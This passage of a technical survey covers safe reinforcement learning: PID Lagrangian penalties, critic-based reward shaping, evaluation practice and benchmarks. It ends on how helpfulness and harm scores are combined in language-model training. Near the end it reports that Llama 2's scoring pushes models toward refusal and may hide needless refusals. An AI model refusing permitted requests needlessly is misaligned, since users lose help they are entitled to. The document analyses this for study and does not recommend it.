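Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the usual update to integral control, a form of feedback control. The weight accumulates past excesses over the budget, so it keeps rising as long as cost is above the budget. It therefore peaks just as cost returns to the budget, and the strong penalty then pushes cost far below it. The weight falls slowly, and by the time it is low, cost is rising again. In plots of training, the weight lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

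Their remedy adds two terms. With $\Delta=J_c-d$ for the current excess and $I$ for the sum of past excesses, kept at or above 0, the weight becomes

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\Big).$$

The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, responds to the current excess and disappears once cost returns to the budget. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, responds to rising cost, even below the budget, and is 0 when cost falls. Adding both terms to the usual update gives PID control, and setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to 0 restores the usual update. The printed algorithm starts with a previous cost of 0, so the entire first measurement counts as a rise unless the code smooths it.

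A small model shows the effect of the proportional term. Suppose the agent's cost stays constant at a weight of 3, falls by 5 per round for each unit of weight above 3, and rises by 5 per round for each unit below. The budget is 25, the cost starts at 45, the integral part of the weight starts at 3, and $K_I$ is 0.05.

| Round | Cost, integral only | Weight, integral only | Cost with $K_P=0.1$ | Weight with $K_P=0.1$ |
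|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 45.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 5.1 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 21.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 25.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 36.6 | 1.6 | 25.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 45.6 | 3.6 | 25.4 | 3.0 |

With the integral term alone, cost returns to its starting value after about twelve rounds. The average over a full cycle is close to the budget, so a guarantee on average cost would not reveal the oscillation. With the proportional term added, the weight jumps immediately and cost settles near 25.

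Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym tasks, including one in which a four-legged robot has to press buttons among hazards. A large $K_I$ of 0.1 also removed most of the swings, but the weight jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. With $K_I=0.001$ and a proportional term, the weight was fairly steady and the reward stayed high. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced total excess cost during training for every $K_I$ below 0.1.

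Other researchers have found less benefit from PID. The *Saute RL* experiments showed no significant difference between PID and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns a separate weight for each state, describes PID as often no better than the plain update in practice. PID may help mostly by making the choice of $K_I$ less critical, which matters less to a team that tunes it carefully. PID also adds more settings to tune, as *CSPO* notes.

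A very unsafe first policy causes another problem, because the sum of past excesses grows large before the agent has had time to improve. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a running average of recent excesses. This limits the growth, but older excesses stop counting, so the average and the weight both decay to 0 once cost equals the budget. In the small model, holding a weight of 3 with $K_P=0.1$ and $K_I=0.05$ would need a permanent excess of 20. Capping the sum instead limits the growth without causing this decay, provided the cap is high enough to allow the weight the task needs.

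The task can also cause swings. In the route example, no gains can make a deterministic agent settle at a cost of 0.05, because its cost jumps between 0.1 and 0 at a weight of 40. If cost jumps between two fixed levels while the weight barely changes, the designer needs to mix policies at random rather than add damping.

### When the weight scales a forecast

In the standard theory, $\lambda$ is a dual variable that weights the same quantity the budget limits. The agent maximises $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$, and the rule for updating $\lambda$ follows from the same expression. RADPO instead updates $\lambda$ using measured cost but applies it to the critic's forecast, which counts some violations more heavily than others. Simsir and colleagues therefore call $\lambda$ a feedback multiplier. If $\lambda$ settles between 0 and its cap, measured cost equals the budget, but the policy may not be the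 best one with that cost.

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a detour and two shortcuts. Shortcut A earns 5 points more than the detour after discounting, with a 10% chance of a violation at step 21. Shortcut B earns 4 points more, with a 10% chance of a violation at step 6. Both shortcuts have an expected cost of 0.1, so with a budget of 0.05 the best plan is to take A half the time and the detour otherwise, for an average gain of 2.5 points.

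With RADPO's discount factors, the accumulated forecast counts the violation at step 21 about 7.8 times and the one at step 6 about 4.6 times. When the penalty coefficient $\beta\lambda$ rises past 3.1, the agent switches from A to B. Its cost stays at 0.1, so the weight keeps rising. Past 8.8, the agent takes the detour. The weight then oscillates around 8.8 and the agent alternates between B and the detour, for an average gain of 2. A weight on the cost itself would have penalised A and B equally, and the agent would have alternated between A and the detour.

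### Tightening the budget during training

SMPO has no adaptive weight. Its scaling factor contains the budget, and Zhang and Guo relax the budget early in training, partly because the new critic's forecasts are unreliable. In epoch $e$, the budget is

$$d'=\left(2-\frac{\min(e,50)}{50}\right)d.$$

With $d=25$, it starts at 50, falls by 0.5 per epoch and reaches 25 at epoch 50. This takes 1.5 million of the 10 million training steps.

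As the budget falls linearly, the reward changes nonlinearly. The table gives the task reward's multiplier for an estimated total cost of 30 and SMPO's base of 3.

| Epoch | 0 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 50 | 35 | 32.5 | 30 | 27.5 | 25 |
| Factor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | −14.6 | −242 |

When an agent's cost stays at 30, its reward barely changes for 35 epochs, and then the penalty becomes severe within the next 15. If reward collapses near the end of the schedule, the designer could try a longer schedule or a smaller base.

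The schedule also ignores the agent's actual cost. If early episodes cost 100, even a budget of 50 gives an astronomically large negative factor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, start the budget at the measured cost instead. If cost is not changing at the start, their moving budget after time $t$ is

$$d'(t)=d+(J_0-d)(1+\kappa t)\,e^{-\kappa t},$$

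where $J_0$ is the initial cost and $\kappa$ sets the speed. With an initial cost of 85, a final budget of 25 and $\kappa=0.1$, it is 69 after 10 rounds, 49 after 20 and 27 after 50. The method adjusts $\lambda$ according to the distance from this moving budget and also estimates disturbances, such as sudden changes in the policy. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations. With a fixed budget, however, their formula reduces to a PID rule with linked gains, so the moving budget may account for part of the improvement.

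### Storing or recomputing the shaped reward

A program can compute the shaped reward either when it collects a step or when it trains on that step. SORL, the method of Honari and colleagues, computes the reward at collection and stores it in the replay buffer. The stored reward stays fixed while the critic, $\lambda$ and the failure penalty $C$ continue to change.

Suppose a step has a task reward of 10. An untrained critic gives it a risk of 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1, so SORL stores a shaped reward of 9. Later, the critic correctly gives the same step a risk of 0.6 and $\lambda$ has risen to 2. The shaped reward should now be −2, but the agent still trains on 9 whenever it draws that step.

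Old violations can also keep a penalty that is now too small. SORL updates $C$ from the range of rewards seen so far, which is usually narrow at first. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a ten-step delay, the minimum penalty is 0.16 if early rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.5, but 1.21 once rewards range from −1 to 1. Violations are most common early in training, so many of them may stay in the buffer with about an eighth of the intended penalty.

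RADPO recomputes the shaped reward for every batch. SMPO stores the estimated total cost when it collects the data, but applies the scaling factor during training. It empties the buffer after each epoch, so the stored estimates are never more than one epoch old.

Recomputing the shaped reward is the safer choice for an off-policy learner. It takes one extra evaluation of the critic per step, and the buffer needs only the raw task reward and cost, plus the cost so far if the formula uses it. But the value network has to learn from rewards that keep changing. Using the slowly updated target critic for shaping would make those changes more gradual.

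### One value network or separate ones

A single value network trained on the shaped reward works with any standard algorithm, but its estimates are correct only for the weight it trained on. Suppose a state has a task value of 20 and an expected future cost of 5. At $\lambda=1$, the network learns a value of 15. If $\lambda$ rises to 3, the correct value is 5. If each update closes 1% of the gap, closing 90% of it takes about 230 updates. During that time, the policy responds to an outdated weight, which adds to the lag that causes oscillation.

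With separate networks for reward and cost, the program computes $V_r-\lambda V_c$, so a new weight takes effect at once. Stooke and colleagues use separate networks for this reason, as do Markowitz and colleagues. Tessler and colleagues use a single network in RCPO, where the weight changes slowly.

The same separation works for other formulas that are linear in $\lambda$. For RADPO's penalty, the second network would learn the accumulated forecast instead of the accumulated cost. SORL's two formulas combine into

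$$\tilde r=\max(r,0)-\lambda\,Q\,|r|,$$

so one network could learn the value of $\max(r,0)$ and another the value of $Q|r|$. SORL's failure penalty would need a third.

RADPO trains its value networks on the shaped reward. When Simsir and colleagues instead moved the penalty into a separate term in the policy update, learning became unstable in two of three tasks, so separate networks are not always more stable.

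### Clipping

Training code often clips rewards to a fixed range to prevent extreme updates. Clipping the shaped reward also limits the safety penalty. Suppose the code raises any reward below −10 to −10. On the shortcut in the route example, a successful trip earns 10 and a violation scores at least −10. The average is then at least $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$, which beats the detour's 6. The agent therefore takes the shortcut for every value of the weight $\lambda$, even as the update rule keeps raising it.

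Stooke and colleagues control the size of updates by dividing the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, which leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged. At $\lambda=9$, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9. But with SAC, dividing the shaped reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the temperature by 10, so the agent acts more randomly unless the code also adjusts the temperature.

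The threshold that triggers the penalty has to be within the critic's output range. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* describes a critic whose output is always below 1, but applies the penalty only when the output exceeds 1. As printed, the penalty is always 0. The weight never changes either, because its update rule uses the same excess over the threshold. Even with a lower threshold, the weight could rise but never fall, because the rule replaces negative excesses with 0. If the code matches the paper, the method's safety gains came from its other parts.

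### Reward normalisation

Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. Doing this before subtracting the penalty changes the meaning of $\lambda$. In the route example, an agent that takes each route half the time has rewards of 10 and 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing by 2 gives 5 and 3, and the agent switches to the detour at a weight of 20 instead of 40. If it starts taking the shortcut 90% of the time, the standard deviation falls to 1.2 and the agent switches at 33, even though the task and settings have not changed.

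Stooke and colleagues demonstrated the problem by multiplying the rewards in a navigation task by 0.1 and by 10. With rewards ten times as large, the weight also has to be ten times as large, and learning proceeded as though they had divided the controller's gains by 10. They corrected this by multiplying the cost gradient by

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert},$$

which gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy at $\lambda=1$. Learning was then nearly identical at all three scales. The ratio can become very large when violations are rare and the cost gradient is close to 0, so an upper limit on it is sensible. A simpler option is to divide the finished shaped reward, penalty included, by one number. This preserves the balance between reward and cost at each moment.

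### Warming up the critic

An untrained critic with outputs between 0 and 1 may give about 0.5 everywhere. Subtracting this estimate from the reward at every step penalises safe and unsafe behaviour alike. RADPO mostly avoids this problem by collecting 30,000 random steps before training and starting $\lambda$ at 0, so the critic's first estimates have no effect on the reward. In two navigation tasks, Simsir and colleagues also delayed the weight updates of a comparison method until after 100,000 steps.

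The critic may not be useful after a fixed number of steps, particularly if the random steps contain few violations. Before letting the weight rise, a designer can check on new episodes whether the critic's forecasts are clearly higher for states shortly before a violation than for other states.

### Common faults

The shaped return is a poor guide to progress because it changes with the weight. Suppose an agent has a task return of 100 and an accumulated cost forecast of 5. At a weight of 10, its shaped return is 50. If the task return drops to 80 and the weight to 2 while the forecast stays the same, the shaped return rises to 70. Task reward, measured cost, the weight and the average penalty per step therefore need separate plots.

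| Fault | Signs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | Task reward and cost are both near 0, and the average penalty is larger than the task reward available. | Lower the penalty coefficient, begin with a looser budget, and wait for the critic before raising the weight. Simsir and colleagues saw an agent fail to learn when the coefficient was too high. |
| Saturated critic | Forecasts are almost the same in every state, near either the top or the bottom of the output range. | Check the cost labels and whether the targets fit the output range. Near the top, try a lower $\gamma_c$. Near the bottom, train on more violations. |
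| Policy drawn to places where the critic is wrongly low | Predicted cost falls while measured cost stays level or rises, and violations occur where forecasts were low. | Compare forecasts with outcomes on new episodes, put a floor of 0 under cost estimates, use the larger of two critics, and subtract the observed cost as well as the forecast. |
| Swings around the budget | Cost and weight rise and fall with the same period, the weight lagging by about a quarter of a cycle. | Add a proportional term, average cost over fewer episodes, and use separate value networks. If cost jumps between two fixed levels, mix policies instead. |
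| Shaped return rises while true reward falls | The weight is falling, negative rewards are turning positive, or the agent is changing the length of its episodes. | Recompute old and new policies' returns with the same critic and weight, check the formula on negative rewards, and select policies by task reward and measured cost. |

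## Measuring the trained policy: what the experiments found

A trained policy needs separate scores for task reward and cost, both taken from the environment's raw signals. The shaped return cannot replace them, especially in comparisons between methods, because each method computes it with its own formula, critic and safety weight.

### What to measure

The three measurements that Bista repeats (final task reward, final constraint satisfaction and violations during learning) come from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. They measure violations during learning by the average cost over all of training, which has to include everything the agent did, not only separate test episodes. Suppose each violation adds 1 to the cost, and two agents train for 10,000 episodes each. The first has a cost of 100 per episode for the first 2,000 episodes,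 the second has a cost of 40, and both have a cost of 20 for the remaining 8,000. Both agents finish at the same cost per episode, but the first caused 360,000 violations during training and the second caused 240,000.

Total violations also depend on how long training lasts. With 1,000-step episodes, an agent that stays exactly at a budget of 25 violations per episode causes 75,000 violations in 3 million steps and 12.5 million in 500 million steps. Published experiments use both training lengths.

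Results vary between training runs, so researchers repeat each run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how their confidence intervals narrowed as they added seeds. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly beyond that, and the team settled on ten. The standard formula for normally distributed results gives the same pattern:

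| Number of runs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval either side of the mean, in standard deviations between runs | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Suppose the average cost is 22, the budget is 25 and the standard deviation between runs is 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true average extends up to 47 with three runs and 29 with ten, both over the budget. Many papers shade one standard deviation around each learning curve, but with three runs the 95% interval is about two and a half times as wide as that band.

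An average over runs can also hide an unsafe policy. Six runs with costs of 10, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 60 average 22.5, but a designer who deploys the last policy gets a cost of 60. Papers should report how many runs exceed the budget as well as the average.

Detecting rare accidents takes many test episodes. A policy that has an accident in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without one, and a 28% chance of completing 128 without one. Simsir and colleagues test RADPO on 20 episodes at each checkpoint, and Tomilin and colleagues test the final policy on 128.

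Comparing methods at a single safety weight can be misleading, because one agent may be more cautious than the other. Training each method at several weights gives a curve of reward against cost. Suppose method A has a reward of 15 at a cost of 25, while method B has one policy with a reward of 12 at a cost of 10 and another with a reward of 20 at a cost of 40. Choosing between B's two policies at random for each episode gives an average reward of 16 at an average cost of 25. Method B is therefore better if the budget limits average cost, even though neither of its policies beats A on both measures.

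*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing one weight from such a set. Among the weights whose return is no more than two standard errors below the return at a weight of 0, it picks the one with the fewest violations. The chosen weight was 0.3 in a grid task, 1 in a navigation task and 10 for a four-legged robot, so a comparison at one shared weight would have been unfair in at least two of the three tasks. The rule allows a larger loss of reward when the results are noisier. If the return at a weight of 0 is 100, a standard error of 2 allows a drop to 96, and a standard error of 10 allows a drop to 80.

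### Test tasks and budgets

Many of these experiments use Safety Gym or a successor. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), presents the suite as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while learning. The suite has 18 benchmark tasks, plus nine for debugging task performance separately from safety. In a typical task, a simulated robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path.

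*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety Gymnasium as the modern successor, with more varied tasks, better simulation and the same emphasis on safety during training. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that researchers have questioned the reliability and reproducibility of several third-party environments for safe learning.

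The four main methods that use a critic's forecast in the reward were tested under very different conditions. SORL and SCPO scale the task reward by predicted risk, SMPO scales it by estimated total cost, and RADPO subtracts predicted risk from it.

| Method | Tasks | Runs per task | Steps per episode | Budget per episode | Share of steps that may be violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORL | 7 robot tasks | Not stated | Ends at the first violation | No budget | None |
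| SCPO | Circle, run, gather, reach and CartSafe | 4 | 250, or up to 300 in CartSafe | 25, 25, 0.2, 10 and 1 | 10%, 10%, 0.08%, 4% and 0.3% |
| SMPO | 6 navigation tasks | 3 | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| RADPO | 4 navigation and 6 speed-limit tasks | 6 | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

A budget of 25 is thus four times as permissive in SCPO's circling task as in SMPO's tasks. The Safety Gymnasium benchmark command published with *SB-TRPO* sets the cost limit to 0 and trains for 20 million steps with five seeds.

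Tasks with the same name can differ between experiments. Simsir and colleagues compared RADPO with ALGD, another method for training safe policies. ALGD's released code used one fixed layout for navigation, ended the episode at the goal or after 400 steps, allowed a cost of 10 and tested each policy in one episode. Simsir and colleagues instead changed the layout every episode, continued for 1,000 steps with new goals, allowed a cost of 25 and tested each policy in 20 episodes. Both versions allow 2.5% of steps to be costly, but an agent can memorise the fixed layout in ALGD's version.

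### Results against other methods

All four teams report that their methods outperformed the comparison methods. None of the papers tabulates final rewards and costs. They give learning curves, and two also plot reward against safety, so a reader can see which method did better but often not by how much.

Honari and colleagues tested SORL in seven simulated tasks. In four, robots had to move fast without falling or exceeding a speed limit. In two, a four-legged robot and a drone had to travel in circles inside a safe region. In the last, a robotic hand had to turn an egg without pressing on it with more than 20 newtons of force. The six comparison methods included RCPO, which adapts a penalty on observed cost, and SQRL, which uses a safety critic to reject risky actions. All of them used SAC as their underlying algorithm.

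SORL did best on both return and failure rate in two tasks. In three others, it had clearly fewer failures at a similar return. In the remaining two, it had higher returns and a failure rate close to the lowest.

Honari and colleagues turned off pretraining for every method, which handicaps SQRL because it relies on a pretrained critic. Return in these tasks also reflects safety as well as skill, because a violation ends the episode. A robot that earns 2 points per step and falls after 300 of 1,000 steps gets 600 points instead of 2,000, so an agent can raise its return just by falling less often. The trade-off plots rescale both return and failure rate, so readers can't tell whether a gap in failure rate is half a percentage point or fifty.

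To test SCPO, Mhamed and Gu trained a simulated ball to circle, run, gather objects and reach a target. They compared SCPO with four constrained methods and with TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. SCPO's cost fell below the budget sooner and varied less between runs. Final returns were similar in most tasks, but SCPO achieved a much higher return in the gathering task, where each blue object earns 10 points and each red one incurs a cost of 1.

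It is unclear how much of this came from multiplying the reward by the chance of staying safe. Mhamed and Gu also gave SCPO's separate cost term its largest weight, 15, in the gathering task, and they did not test the method there without that term. SCPO builds on PPO, while the comparison methods come from another team's code and mostly build on TRPO. A comparison with PPO plus an adaptive penalty would have separated the effect of the critic from the effect of the underlying algorithm. In CartSafe, the only comparison is with plain PPO, which ignores safety.

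Zhang and Guo trained SMPO for 10 million steps in six Safety Gym tasks. Its final safety cost was close to the budget of 25. It earned more reward than both PPO-Lagrangian, which adapts a penalty on observed cost, and CPQ, which stops some value updates in potentially unsafe states. PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) sometimes earned more, but they far exceeded the budget. In the harder goal tasks, PointGoal2 and CarGoal2, SMPO earned about as much reward as CPO with a much lower safety cost.

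In PointPush1, where a robot pushes an object to a target, plain PPO earned no more reward than SMPO even though it had no cost limit. A fully trained unconstrained agent should earn at least as much as a constrained one, so PPO may have got stuck before it finished learning, or three runs may have been too few to reveal the difference. CPQ is also a weak comparison, because Zhang and Guo adapted it to live training from a method designed to learn from fixed recordings.

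Simsir and colleagues report the broadest results. They compared RADPO with five safe methods on ten Safety Gymnasium tasks by average reward and cost near the end of training.

| Tasks | RADPO's result |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1, CarCircle1 | Higher return and lower cost than every comparison method |
| PointGoal1, CarGoal1 | Highest return |
| HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Swimmer, Walker2d | No comparison method was better on one measure without being worse on the other |
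| Ant, Hopper | Comparison methods had better combinations of return and cost |

A version of RADPO that ignored safety earned high returns but usually went far over the budget, so the tasks do require a trade-off.

Simsir and colleagues' comparison of RADPO with PPO-Lagrangian was uneven. They tuned five of RADPO's settings for each task but ran PPO-Lagrangian at its published settings, and for only 1 to 3 million steps. PPO usually needs more steps than a method with a replay buffer, and Zhang and Guo trained their PPO-based agents for 10 million.

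Changing a single learning rate or loss term in a comparison method can also make it fail. When Simsir and colleagues raised SAC-Lagrangian's policy learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003, its return in PointGoal1 fell to about zero. They used the higher rate for the speed-limit tasks but kept the lower one for the goal tasks. ALGD learned nothing useful without a loss term that is in its released code but not described in its paper.

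### Testing the forecast itself

A safe method may outperform others because of its underlying algorithm, its tuning or its safety critic. Ablation experiments remove or replace one part to see what it contributes. For reward shaping, the most informative ablation replaces the critic's cost forecast with the observed cost and leaves everything else the same.

In three tasks, Simsir and colleagues compared RADPO with an agent penalised for observed cost. In CarGoal1, where a car-like robot drives to goals among hazards, that agent had a higher return but stayed over the cost budget, while RADPO ended close to the budget. The results in the other two tasks resembled those against the total-cost critic. RADPO had fewer late violations in PointCircle1, and a lower cost but less return in the running task HalfCheetah.

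A fair comparison needs penalties of similar strength, so Simsir and colleagues measured the average penalty in matched runs and adjusted the coefficient $\beta$ for each version to equalise it. In HalfCheetah, this gave 1.5 for RADPO and 2.467 for the observed cost. But in the other two tasks, both versions had a coefficient of 0.05. With equal coefficients, the observed-cost version penalises the same behaviour less, because RADPO's forecast is at its maximum during a violation and also adds a penalty at the steps before it.

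The table shows the difference for an agent that is certain to enter a hazard after a long safe stretch. It uses RADPO's critic discount of 0.9 and does not discount reward.

| Steps inside the hazard | Total observed cost | Total forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 109 | 1.1 |

The adaptive safety weight could rise to make up the difference, but it is capped at 10, so the observed-cost agent loses at most $10\times0.05=0.5$ points for each step in a hazard. Its higher cost in CarGoal1 may therefore come partly from a weaker penalty. Testing this agent with a higher cap or a larger coefficient would show how much of the improvement comes from early warning.

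The comparison with the total-cost critic is better matched. That critic has larger outputs, so in CarGoal1 it was given a coefficient of 0.01, a fifth of RADPO's. It led to less reward and more violations there.

Moving the penalty into the policy update destabilised learning in the two navigation tasks but worked better in HalfCheetah, where the agent kept a higher return while staying near the budget. This version also used the total-cost critic, so the instability may not come from the penalty's position alone.

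SORL's six comparison methods include a simpler control, SAC+C, which gives the agent the same kind of failure penalty but does not scale the reward with a critic. The results above therefore suggest that scaling helped, but Honari and colleagues do not discuss the size of that gain separately.

The SORL experiments varied $\Delta$, the margin in the method's worst-case safety condition, on two robots. The values included −100 and −50, at which the safety condition fails, and about 500 and 300. A low $\Delta$ gave higher returns with fewer violations for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, while a high $\Delta$ worked better for the four-legged Ant.

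Honari and colleagues suggest that the robots' dynamics explain the difference. A low $\Delta$ comes with a larger safety weight, which would explain why the Walker2D agents had fewer violations, but not the Ant result. The experiments covered only two robots and gave opposite results, so a designer has no basis for choosing $\Delta$ in advance and has to accept some violations while trying different values.

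In Zhang and Guo's ablations, removing parts of SMPO mainly affected how fast or how steadily reward rose. None of the ablations tested whether the forecast was necessary, which they could have done by replacing the estimated total cost with the cost so far.

Mhamed and Gu also tested another part of SCPO, which adds the cost accumulated so far to the agent's state. In a task that rewards speed but adds a cost above a speed limit, the agent with this input accelerated and then held a constant speed. The agent without it accelerated and then slowed down, probably because it could not tell when it would exceed the cost budget. The two had similar returns, but the agent with the input learned faster. Part of SCPO's advantage over its comparison methods may therefore come from the extra input rather than the shaped reward.

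### Where early warning helps

The results from all ten tasks broadly fit the view of Simsir and colleagues that forecasts help most with hazards an agent can steer around. RADPO's best results came in the four navigation tasks, and the two tasks where other methods did better both have speed limits. On one fixed layout of PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian passed close to the hazards and occasionally entered them, while RADPO stayed farther away.

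In a navigation task, the robot can often avoid a violation by taking a small detour, which loses little reward. Under a speed limit, it has no similar option because it earns its reward by moving fast. A robot that breaks the limit for 100 steps already receives 100 penalties from the observed cost, and adding a forecast increases the total by only about 9%. A penalty can slow the robot down, but forecasting violations does not help it earn more reward at the permitted speed.

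The other studies provide weaker support. SCPO's largest gain was in the gathering task, where the dangerous objects have definite positions, but this was also the task with the heaviest cost term. All six of SMPO's tasks involve navigating around hazards, so they cannot show whether it would do worse elsewhere. SORL did well in all four of its tasks with speed limits, which seems to contradict the pattern. However, the robots in those tasks could also fail by falling, which a critic can often predict, and each episode ended at the first speeding violation, so speeding could not continue for long.

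The evidence for this pattern therefore comes mostly from RADPO, and from average differences between groups of tasks that also differ in other ways. The navigation tasks all had 3 million training steps, while five of the six speed-limit tasks had 1 million. RADPO's coefficient $\beta$ also varied far more among the speed-limit tasks than among the navigation tasks, where it was 0.05 or 0.10. A stronger test would change only the type of violation. For example, the same robot could earn the same reward for reaching goals, with a cost for entering hazards in one version and for speeding in another.

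### Comparing the studies

No two of the four methods appear in the same experiment. Each team compared its method with an agent that used an adaptive penalty on observed cost, but built that agent on a different algorithm: Honari and colleagues used SAC, Zhang and Guo used PPO, and Mhamed and Gu used TRPO. Improvements over these different agents cannot be directly compared or combined.

Tomilin and colleagues offer more independent evidence about safe reinforcement learning in general. They tested seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight types of task, with ten seeds, 500 million steps and a cost budget of 25. One of the seven, PPOCost, subtracts observed cost from the reward, and two others adapt the penalty during training, one using PID control. No method was best across all the tasks. Agents that learned from camera images mostly failed to find safe policies.

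This result is a reason to be cautious about claims that a method is generally better when they are based on four to ten tasks. The result does not settle whether forecasts help, because none of the seven methods uses a safety critic's output in the reward.

A direct comparison of SORL, SCPO, SMPO, RADPO and an adaptive penalty on observed cost would be feasible. Training each at five settings with ten seeds would take 250 runs per task. On one consumer graphics card, RADPO took about 4.1 milliseconds per step in PointGoal1, including training. At that speed, a run of 3 million steps takes about three and a half hours, and all 250 runs would take about 36 days on one card or four days on ten. The CRAX simulator could shorten this, since its developers report training up to 200 times as fast as on comparable CPU-based benchmarks.

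## Combining helpfulness and harm scores when training language models

When developers train a language model, they also have to combine two scores into one reward. One learned score rates how helpful the model's answer to a prompt is, and another rates how harmful it is. The whole answer can count as a single action, and both scores are based on the finished text. This leaves little to predict, unlike in the braking example, where the mistake came fourteen steps before any cost.

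PPO usually uses a value network to estimate the final score from an unfinished answer, which helps identify the words that raised or lowered the score. This estimate is not part of the reward, so the outcome of training depends mostly on how the helpfulness and harm scores are combined.

Suppose a user asks how to disable a certain burglar alarm, and the model samples three answers. The scores run from 0 to 1.

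| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Partial safe answer: how such alarms work and who can service one | 0.60 | 0.90 |

### A weighted difference: Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

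The harmlessness labels train a cost model $C$. For a pair in which answer $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(z_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(z_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The other two push unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below it, which gives the budget a fixed reference point.

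The language model then trains on $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ adapts to the average cost. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses the same method and also divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$.

Unlike the costs in earlier sections, $C$ can be negative. Four answers with a cost of −1 therefore cancel out one answer with a cost of 4 in the average, and an answer that is already safe can receive a higher reward by becoming safer. Later methods address the weakness of the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a limit that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

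Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. Each round added new labels, and the later rounds added new attack prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to the formula alone.

A closer test compared the adaptive weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one score but worsened the other. Judged by GPT-4, weights of 1 and 2 did better on balance but still worse than the adaptive weight. The test skipped some ranges, such as between 2 and 5, where a fixed weight might have matched the adaptive one.

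### A switch between scores: Llama 2

Meta's chat models of the same year used one score at a time. *Llama 2* (2023) defines the combined score as

$$R=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } s<0.15,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Helpfulness has no effect on the reward for a tagged prompt, and safety affects the reward for any other prompt only if the answer's safety score falls below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.15, the safety model caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The tags therefore matter a great deal, because an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt receives its full helpfulness score if the safety model doesn't flag it.

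The switch also makes the combined score jump. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets a combined score of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.95 if its safety score is 0.16.

Before training, the algorithm replaces $R$ with its logit, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, and rescales the results to a standard spread. The logit stretches differences near 0 and 1. On a tagged prompt, the refusal scores highest, followed by the partial answer and then the full instructions. The gap between the first two is a tenth of the gap between the last two before the logit and almost two fifths after it, so training pushes the model more strongly towards refusal.

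Meta varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 samples, alongside about 900,000 helpfulness samples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and needless refusals on a few sensitive topics could go unnoticed in the helpfulness average.

### A product: safe-completion training

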